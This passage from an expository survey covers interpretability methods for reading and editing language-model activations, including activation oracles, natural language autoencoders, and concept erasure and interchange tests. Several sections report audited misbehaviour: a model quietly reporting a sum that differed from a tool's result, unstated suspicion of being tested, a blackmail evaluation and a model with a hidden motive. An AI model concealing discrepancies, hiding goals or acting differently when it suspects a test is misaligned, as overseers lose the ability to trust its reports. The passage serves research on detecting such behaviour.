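Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, and its answer contained only the count. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another model, trained to please biased reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". These readings are more surprising than a correct next-token prediction, and nobody chose the words in advance. However, the lens can display only concepts that correspond to single tokens,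 and its output in roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. Averaging can also hide a concept. If a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect on "yes" is zero.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small study by a self-described beginner, did not reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and it was also worse at predicting later tokens. This is weak evidence about large models, since the author computed the Jacobian from at most 150 sequences and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

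In one of that post's checks, the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J. The Jacobian lens then seemed to win at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top predictions were nearly all commas, spaces and other common tokens. Any lens can rank the right token highly just by favouring frequent ones, without reading much from the activation.

### Asking another model about the activation

Activation oracles give answers in sentences. An oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers fine-tune to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put a placeholder token in the prompt for each activation v and, after the second layer, changed the oracle's own activation h at that token to

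h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

so that the added vector always has the same length as h. A researcher can then ask a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification of texts, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. An oracle is therefore label-free only for the concept the researcher finally asks about. Using it this way assumes that skill at answering the training questions carries over to new ones.

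Sometimes it does. One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, even though its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. But Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracle often guesses wrongly and gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty.

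Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, offer a partial remedy. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained. They also found that a common way of scoring oracles underestimates them. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle answered "No" to nearly everything and had an accuracy of 0.50. Its relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

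When labels for the concept exist, an oracle seems to offer little. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles further on several specific tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model suddenly abandoned a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 on that question when given activations from the last 50 tokens, which was better than a model that had the whole text. It scored 1.26 when given the last activation alone.

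### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no question. They consist of two language models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the early layers of the model, receives the description and tries to rebuild the activation. In each training step, the verbaliser writes descriptions z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns each of them into an estimate ĥ(z), and the verbaliser gets a reward based on

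−‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

so descriptions that allow a better reconstruction become more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right.

Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and guessed which features a language model would be using to predict what came next. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the reward training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method uses no concept labels, but Claude's guesses shape the vocabulary of its descriptions from the start.

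The descriptions helped in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This prompted researchers to search the training data, where they found examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 beforehand, and a separate analysis of its internal computation confirmed this.

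They also used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions expressed this suspicion. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never stated the suspicion. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, so an unflagged response is not good evidence that the model suspected nothing.

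In the audit of the model with a hidden motive, agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the motive without access to training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made the verbaliser from that same model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. The verbaliser may have drawn the study from its own weights when an activation pointed in roughly the right direction. Either source can help an auditor find what is wrong with the model, but only information from the activation would show what the model was representing at that moment.

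### How often are the descriptions false?

Claims about the text a model was reading are easy to check, unlike claims such as "the model suspects a test", which nobody can check directly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for how often the text supported the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about it. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about other details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

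Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. They recommend reading the descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since these were more often true.

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a false description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the reward depends only on whether the text identifies the activation. For example, the verbaliser could always write "London" for activations about Paris. If the reconstructor learned to turn "London" into those activations, it would rebuild them perfectly even though the description was always wrong.

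*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the warm start of one autoencoder, Claude wrote false statements about the texts instead of honest guesses. After the full training, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal start, but Claude, as judge, rated only 0.7% of its claims as true. For the autoencoder with the normal start, the share of claims rated true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% after the full training.

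The reward removes some kinds of falsehood. In a variant of the experiment, every description in the warm start ended with a demand that Carthage be destroyed. Reward training eliminated this sentence within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space and gives no information about the activation. A false detail that varies with the activation can remain, because it helps the reconstructor.

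*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found evidence of this on another Qwen model, where the text failed to support about 90% of the specific claims. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.072, so the mostly false details carried much of the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and they used a different model and deleted claims instead of replacing them. In the *Fixing rewards* post, adding a reward for using names and numbers that occur in the text raised the share that did from 12% to 42%. The FVE hardly changed, so readings that differ greatly in accuracy can give almost equally good reconstructions.

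*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changes the reconstruction step instead. Many activations can fit the same description, but the usual reward depends on only a single best guess at the activation. The paper's reconstructor models the whole distribution of compatible activations. On three families of models, this limited the growth of false claims while keeping the benefits of the original method.

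### Activation or guesswork?

Even a true description may add nothing to what we could learn from the text alone. An oracle could reconstruct the text from the activation and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. It could also answer from what it learned in training. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) concluded in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that these two processes explained many apparent successes of the publicly released oracles.

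The simplest test is to give a model the text instead of the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, did this for questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1, a reader trained to answer questions about activations averaged 0.64 accuracy, as did the same base model given only the text. On Ministral, the text-only model did better, with 0.68 against the reader's 0.61. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a reader has found anything beyond the input.

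A better test uses facts that the model under study has learned but the reader has not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people and then gave it only their names. When the biographies matched what someone might guess from a name, the reader gave the right country for 72% of the people. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts so that they could not be guessed from the names. The reader got nothing right when the researchers also invented the countries and other attributes.

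They then taught the invented facts to the reader instead of the model under study. The reader correctly stated between 12% and 45% of them, depending on the attribute. Some of these may have been lucky guesses among a handful of possible answers, but the model's activations could not have contained the facts. The reader most likely got the name from the activation and recalled the facts from its own training.

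Readers do sometimes report what a model has learned. On a similar set of shuffled biographies, the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues answered about 14% of questions correctly on open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The names gave no clue to the answers, and the oracles had not learned the biographies.

The most convincing design keeps the text and the verbaliser the same and changes only the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word, and gave all three the same user message. It then applied the original model's verbaliser, without further training, to their activations at the tokens of that message. The verbaliser named the right secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, depending on the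 model. Neither text inversion nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain the three different answers, because the text and the verbaliser were the same for all three models.

In related work on evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the descriptions tended to mention testing less often. This could mean that the model had become less suspicious, or that the verbaliser was guessing from traces of the text. The number of mentions also rose when they added a vector for "being tested" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. This is better evidence that the verbaliser reads the activations, but it doesn't show that the model suspected a test before the researchers changed them.

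*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) removes another source of guesswork by separating the reading from the answering. It trains one model to turn an activation into text without seeing any question, and a second model then answers from that text alone, so the wording of a question can't influence the reading. However, the first model is trained to recover the original input text (text inversion), so it may miss what the model under study has added to that text.

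All of these tests assume that the reader comes from a model without the trait in question, but an auditor may not have such a model. *Activation oracles significantly underperform…* reports that oracles built from a model that already had an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. The verbaliser in Anthropic's audit succeeded even though it came from the altered model. Still, if an oracle may have inherited a behaviour, its failure to report that behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

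## How can one test whether the model uses what a probe reads?

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the model's representation of it and check whether the output changes as expected. They can erase the representation, switch it to the opposite value or copy in its value from another input. Each test requires an edit that changes the whole representation of the concept and nothing else, which is hard to achieve and hard to verify.

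### Readable but never needed

Probe accuracy alone can't show that a model uses what a probe reads, because networks carry information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They built one training set entirely from pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe reached 82.8% on a network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence, compared with 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses.

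Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%, so the probe could still read some information about tense, whether or not the task needed it.

In a synthetic version of the task, the right answer depended only on the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect whether a string contained it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller activations kept less of this useless information and solved the task equally well. Current language models have thousands of coordinates per activation, so they can presumably hold a lot of information that a given task does not need.

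### Erasing a concept

If a model uses a concept, removing it should make the model worse at its task. The simplest removal takes a linear probe with weights w and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along w:

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

Removing a probe's direction makes that probe give every text the same score, but a new probe can often still read the concept from other directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore fits a new probe to what is left, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than always guessing the most common class.

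The earlier example of four reviews illustrates this. The positive reviews are at (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the negative ones are at (−0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). Removing the direction from Fisher's discriminant, (1, −1), leaves only the sum of the two coordinates, which is 2 and 0 for the positive reviews and 0 and −2 for the negative ones. A second probe can still rank them with an AUROC of 0.875. INLP would have to remove another direction, which would leave nothing because there are only two coordinates. Removing the direction of the mean difference, (1, 0), is enough alone, because the second coordinate is 0.5 and −0.5 in both classes.

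In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the activations just before the word-prediction layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing random directions |
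|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

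The most striking case is phrase boundaries, which a probe could read with over 80% accuracy, yet removing them did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. BERT may also have used the phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The word accuracies are so high because BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%.

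The first row is much weaker evidence than it looks. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations destroys most of the activation, whatever those directions encode, and accuracy in the random control fell to 12.3%. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased property back to the model as an explicit label and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for parts of speech. For grammatical links it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too.

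### Erasure with a guarantee

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the mean difference once hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and distorted the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why by proving that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation.

Half of the proof is short. A probe's average score for a class is w·(class average) + b, so if the class averages are equal, the average scores are too. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at the average score. A probe that always outputs this shared average score therefore does at least as well as the original probe.

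Many transformations make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one with the smallest average squared change to the activations among all those that consist of a matrix and a shift:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For two classes with mean difference d, if the covariance Σ of all the activations is invertible, the formula becomes

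r(h) = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d] d

LEACE thus moves each activation along the mean difference, by an amount that depends on a score adjusted for the covariance. In the example with four reviews, it turns (x, y) into (y, y), so the two classes end up at the same two points. Every review moves by 1. Removing the mean difference by ordinary projection moves two reviews by 0.5 and two by 1.5, so the average squared change is 1.25, compared with 1 for LEACE.

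Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments and found that INLP failed the control for two properties. Removing grammatical links lowered word accuracy to 8.7%, but removing as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%. For the 45 parts of speech, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%.

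To erase grammatical links, LEACE removed only 41 directions. Accuracy fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% when 41 random directions were removed. When LEACE erased the 45 parts of speech, accuracy fell to 71.0%, compared with 94.0% for random directions. BERT's output seems to depend on both properties, but erasing grammatical links lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Using mean differences instead of LEACE lowered it by about 15 points. Erasing the 12 parts of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy by 68 points on determiners, such as "the", but not at all on verbs. That may be because knowing that a word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, whereas knowing that it is a verb leaves thousands.

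The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the exclusive-or example, both class averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and a quadratic probe or the next layer's MLP could still read the label. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully fitted logistic probe must have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data, so its failure there is not evidence that the erasure works on new data. The paper also shows, partly with medical images, that a concept can stay linearly readable among examples with the same task label.

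Erasing a concept at one layer also does not stop later layers from recomputing it from other tokens. *LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations already changed by the earlier ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. In Pythia-12B the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 a predictor would get from token frequencies alone. This suggests that scrubbing disrupted more than the model's use of parts of speech.

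### Switching a concept to its opposite

Predicting only that accuracy will drop is vague, because almost any disturbance can cause a drop. Switching a concept to its opposite allows a more specific test, because the researcher can predict which error the model should make.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) has BERT fill in the masked verb in sentences such as "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy". The verb belongs to the main clause, so the correct form is "is", which agrees with "skater". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as part of the clause about the officers, it should choose "are".

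Their method, AlterRep, starts from the directions w₁, w₂, … that INLP finds for the difference between words inside and outside such a clause. These have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. AlterRep splits the activation into its parts along these directions and a remainder h₀, and then makes all the scores positive or all of them negative:

h⁺ = h₀ + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h₀ − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

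The activation h⁺ encodes "inside the clause" and h⁻ encodes "outside". Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4, which made the concept's part of the activation four times as large. All the verbs in their training sentences were in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number directly.

Probes could read the clause boundary in every layer of BERT, but the edits changed the verb as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types. These results are better evidence that the model uses the information than a general loss of accuracy would be, because the edits changed the choice between "is" and "are" as the researchers had predicted from grammar.

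A nonlinear probe has no single direction to flip, so researchers follow its gradient, which shows how each coordinate affects the probe's loss. The simplest version takes one step,

h(new) = h − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the desired label)

which moves every coordinate by a small amount ε towards the label that the researcher wants. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) did this with probes for distances in a grammatical tree, using sentences that allow two readings. Pushing the activations towards one reading shifted BERT's predictions for a hidden word as that reading requires. Probes with several layers worked better than a linear one. A probe for depth in the tree did not produce consistent changes.

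Edits that follow a probe's gradients may exploit quirks of the probe. Gradient-based algorithms can find tiny changes to a photograph's pixels that make an image classifier mislabel it, and the same algorithms can change a probe's answer without changing how the model represents the concept.

### Did the edit change the right thing?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), Canby, Davies and colleagues check edits with validation probes, which they train on separate data and never use to make the edit. An edit's completeness measures how fully it changed the target concept. If the edit is meant to switch the concept to a new value, completeness is the probability the validation probe gives to that value. If the edit is meant to erase the concept, completeness is 1 when the probe gives all values equal probability and 0 when it is certain of one.

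Selectivity measures how little the edit changed other concepts, judged by how much the outputs of the validation probes for those concepts change. It is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which is the difference between two accuracies. Canby and colleagues define a reliability score as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

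They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the concept to leave alone was the grammatical number of the nearest noun, "keys". The table gives the results for the last layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
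| FGSM | Nonlinear switch, one gradient step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch, several attacks combined | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch, repeated gradient steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. BERT may therefore encode the subject's number less linearly in its earlier layers, although Canby and colleagues do not claim to have established this.

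The low scores for erasure are hard to interpret. AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so their scores differ because of how each method used the probes. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probes' confident answers on erased activations may be guesses, because no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number and so an erased activation resembles nothing in those probes' training data. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

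A complete edit doesn't show that the model uses the concept, because completeness is measured with another probe. To test for use, Canby and colleagues measured how often BERT chose the correct verb form. AlterRep lowered this accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero. But they made the edit in the last layer, directly before the output, where the subject's number and the form of the coming verb are almost impossible to tell apart.

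That problem is more serious for HDMI, a newer method introduced in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026). HDMI follows the gradient of the model's own output instead of using an editing probe. To switch "is" to "are", it moves the activation in the direction that raises the score of "are" and lowers that of "is". On agreement sentences, its reliability was 0.87 for Llama-3-8B and 0.89 for Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep and 0.42 and 0.61 for FGSM. AlterRep scored higher than FGSM on Llama but lower on Pythia, so Canby and colleagues' ranking for the last layer of BERT does not hold for every model.

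HDMI gives little evidence about whether a model uses what a probe reads, though it may be a good way to control the model. In the last layer, adding the difference between the output layer's rows for "are" and "is" always favours "are", even if the model's output doesn't depend on the subject. The validation probe then classifies the subject as plural, perhaps only because plural subjects and plural verbs nearly always occur together in its training data.

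### Copying a value from another input

All of these edits create an artificial value for the concept. An interchange intervention takes the value from a real input instead. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activation into the base run, and lets the model finish. For a direction u of length 1, the new activation is

h(new) = h(base) + (u·h(source) − u·h(base)) u

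If u carries only sentiment, copying its value from a positive review of one film into a negative review of another should make the output positive without changing which film the model writes about.

The method can also test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" if both inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs (x₁, x₂) by 20 degrees to get two neurons, adds their values and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true". The proposed algorithm stores each input separately and checks whether both are 1.

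Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first input's value should turn the answer from false to true. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base, and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source. Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false, so the algorithm seems wrong. But if we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate and rotating back gives 0.08, so the answer becomes true. The network does store each input separately, but each one is spread across both neurons.

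Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until copying its chosen coordinates changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with one group of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm and another for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. Interchange intervention accuracy measures the result as the share of copies after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score for every variable means all the interventions have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

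Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks, but the results support different conclusions. In the first task, a network decided whether two pairs of objects were either both equal or both unequal. It stored whether each pair was equal in a form that they could not break down into the individual objects. In the second, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word, as "dog" implies "mammal". The coordinates that seemed to hold the relation between the two words turned out to hold each word separately. Copying both words also copies their relation, so a perfect score did not show that the model had already computed it.

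### A pathway that is normally idle

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that copying a value along a direction can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. A second coordinate is 0 on every normal input, but changing it would strongly affect later layers.

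A probe along the direction halfway between the two coordinates reads the concept perfectly, because of the first coordinate. Copying the value along this direction from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) moves the base to (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and changes the output, although copying either coordinate alone would not change the output. The direction passes both the probing test and the interchange test, even though the model never uses it to transmit the concept.

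One check is to split the direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that they can read, then copy only the readable part. In the example, the effect disappears. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this argument's definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would consider good. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how the experimenters had trained and tested their directions.

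The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but the example shows that they can occur. Normal inputs never produce an activation of (0, 1), so comparing edited activations with ordinary ones should reveal this kind of failure.

### When the map can do anything

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that almost any network then matches almost any algorithm for its task perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

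- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- Some activation at each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible enough map can work like a lookup table and itself perform the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network. Because each input produces a different activation, the map can identify the input, assign it the values that the algorithm would compute, and send each new combination of values to an activation that produces the right output.

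This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the name before "gave" was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm's interchange accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

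If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss concepts that the model encodes nonlinearly, but they learn nothing from a successful test if they allow every map. The same difficulty arises in choosing how powerful a probe should be, and intervening on the model does not remove it.

Testing a map on new content and preferring linear maps both help, but only partly. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low, so new content can expose a map that has memorised its examples. On the largest Pythia model they tested, with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training. However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the preference for linear maps, and even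 linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

### What each test supports

A change in the model's output after an edit is stronger evidence of use if the researcher didn't use the output to choose the edit. INLP, LEACE and AlterRep use only activations and labels, so if the output changes as predicted, that is evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Distributed alignment search is fitted to the output, so its success on the fitting examples is partly a result of the fitting. The evidence has to come from testing it on new content and from running the same search on an untrained network. HDMI optimises the output on every example, so a changed output is no evidence of use.

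If an edit has no effect, the model may still use the concept. It may have a second copy of the concept, or the edit may have missed the directions the model uses. A null result is more convincing if validation probes confirm that the edit was complete and if erasing the concept at every layer also makes no difference.

| Test | Claim that a success supports | Control that it needs | What may still be wrong |
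|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure with INLP or LEACE | The output depends on linearly decodable information at that layer | Removing as many random directions does less damage | A correlated concept may have caused the damage |
| Switch with AlterRep | The output responds to the probe's directions as the concept predicts | Random directions do not cause the same specific error | The edited value may be larger than any normal one |
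| Switch with a nonlinear probe's gradient | The output responds to a change that the probe reads as the concept | Separate validation probes confirm the change and find little else altered | The edit may exploit quirks of the probe |
| Interchange with distributed alignment search | In the tested inputs, copying these coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts | The result holds for new content, and the same search fails on an untrained network | The change may work through an idle pathway, or another algorithm may fit equally well |

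## Is the best direction for reading a concept also the best for steering it?

The best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best for steering it. A direction is good for reading a concept if scores along it separate examples with the concept from examples without it. A probe can improve this separation by cancelling variation unrelated to the concept, and the weights that do the cancelling become part of the probe direction. Adding that direction to an activation therefore also changes coordinates that the concept does not affect.

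### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem when they tried to interpret linear classifiers trained on recordings from many sensors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discuss which methods allow such interpretations. In a companion paper, *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models*, they call weights that isolate a signal "extraction filters".

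Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

where s is the signal, such as how positive a review is, and n is unrelated variation. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. These weights are the filter. When s rises by 1 and n stays the same, the activation moves by (1, 0), which is the pattern. The second coordinate contains no information about s, but it has a weight of −1 because the filter needs it to subtract n.

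In brain recordings, n might come from heartbeats or blinking. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, explain how to turn a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. In the example, if s has variance 1 and is unrelated to n, this turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). They applied the method to magnetic recordings from twenty volunteers looking at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. In the patterns, the signal appeared at the back of the head after 100 milliseconds and at the sides after 300, as expected from the order in which the brain processes images. This was less clear in the raw weights. If the classifier is poor, its weights are unreliable, and so is the pattern computed from them.

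For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern turns out to be the mean difference. Fisher's discriminant, introduced earlier as a probe, has weights w = Σ⁻¹d, where d is the mean difference and Σ the covariance within each class. Multiplying by Σ returns d. Using the covariance of all the activations instead adds a term for the distance between the classes, and if a share π of the examples is positive, the result is

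(Σ + π(1 − π)ddᵀ) Σ⁻¹d = [1 + π(1 − π) d·Σ⁻¹d] d

The bracket is a single number, so the direction is still d.

### A probe that reads well and steers badly

Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9, and the mean difference is (1, 0). Fisher's discriminant then points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away from the mean difference. Because the coordinates rise and fall together, subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first removes much of the variation within a class.

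If the scores are normally distributed, a direction's AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(gap / (√2 × spread))

where gap is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, spread is the standard deviation within each class, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Scored with (1, 0), the classes have a gap of 1 and a spread of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. With (1, −0.9), the gap is still 1 but the spread falls to 0.44, and the AUROC rises to 0.95. No other direction separates these two classes better.

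Now suppose later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises the sum by 1. A push of the same length along the probe direction raises it by only 0.07, because the increase in the first coordinate and the decrease in the second nearly cancel.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that later layers compute the sum. If they instead computed x₁ − 0.9x₂, as the probe does, the push along the probe direction would change their result by 1.35 and the push along the mean difference by 1, so the probe direction would be the better steering vector. The geometry of the activations therefore shows why the best directions for reading and steering can differ, but not whether they do in a particular model.

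### Testing the directions in between

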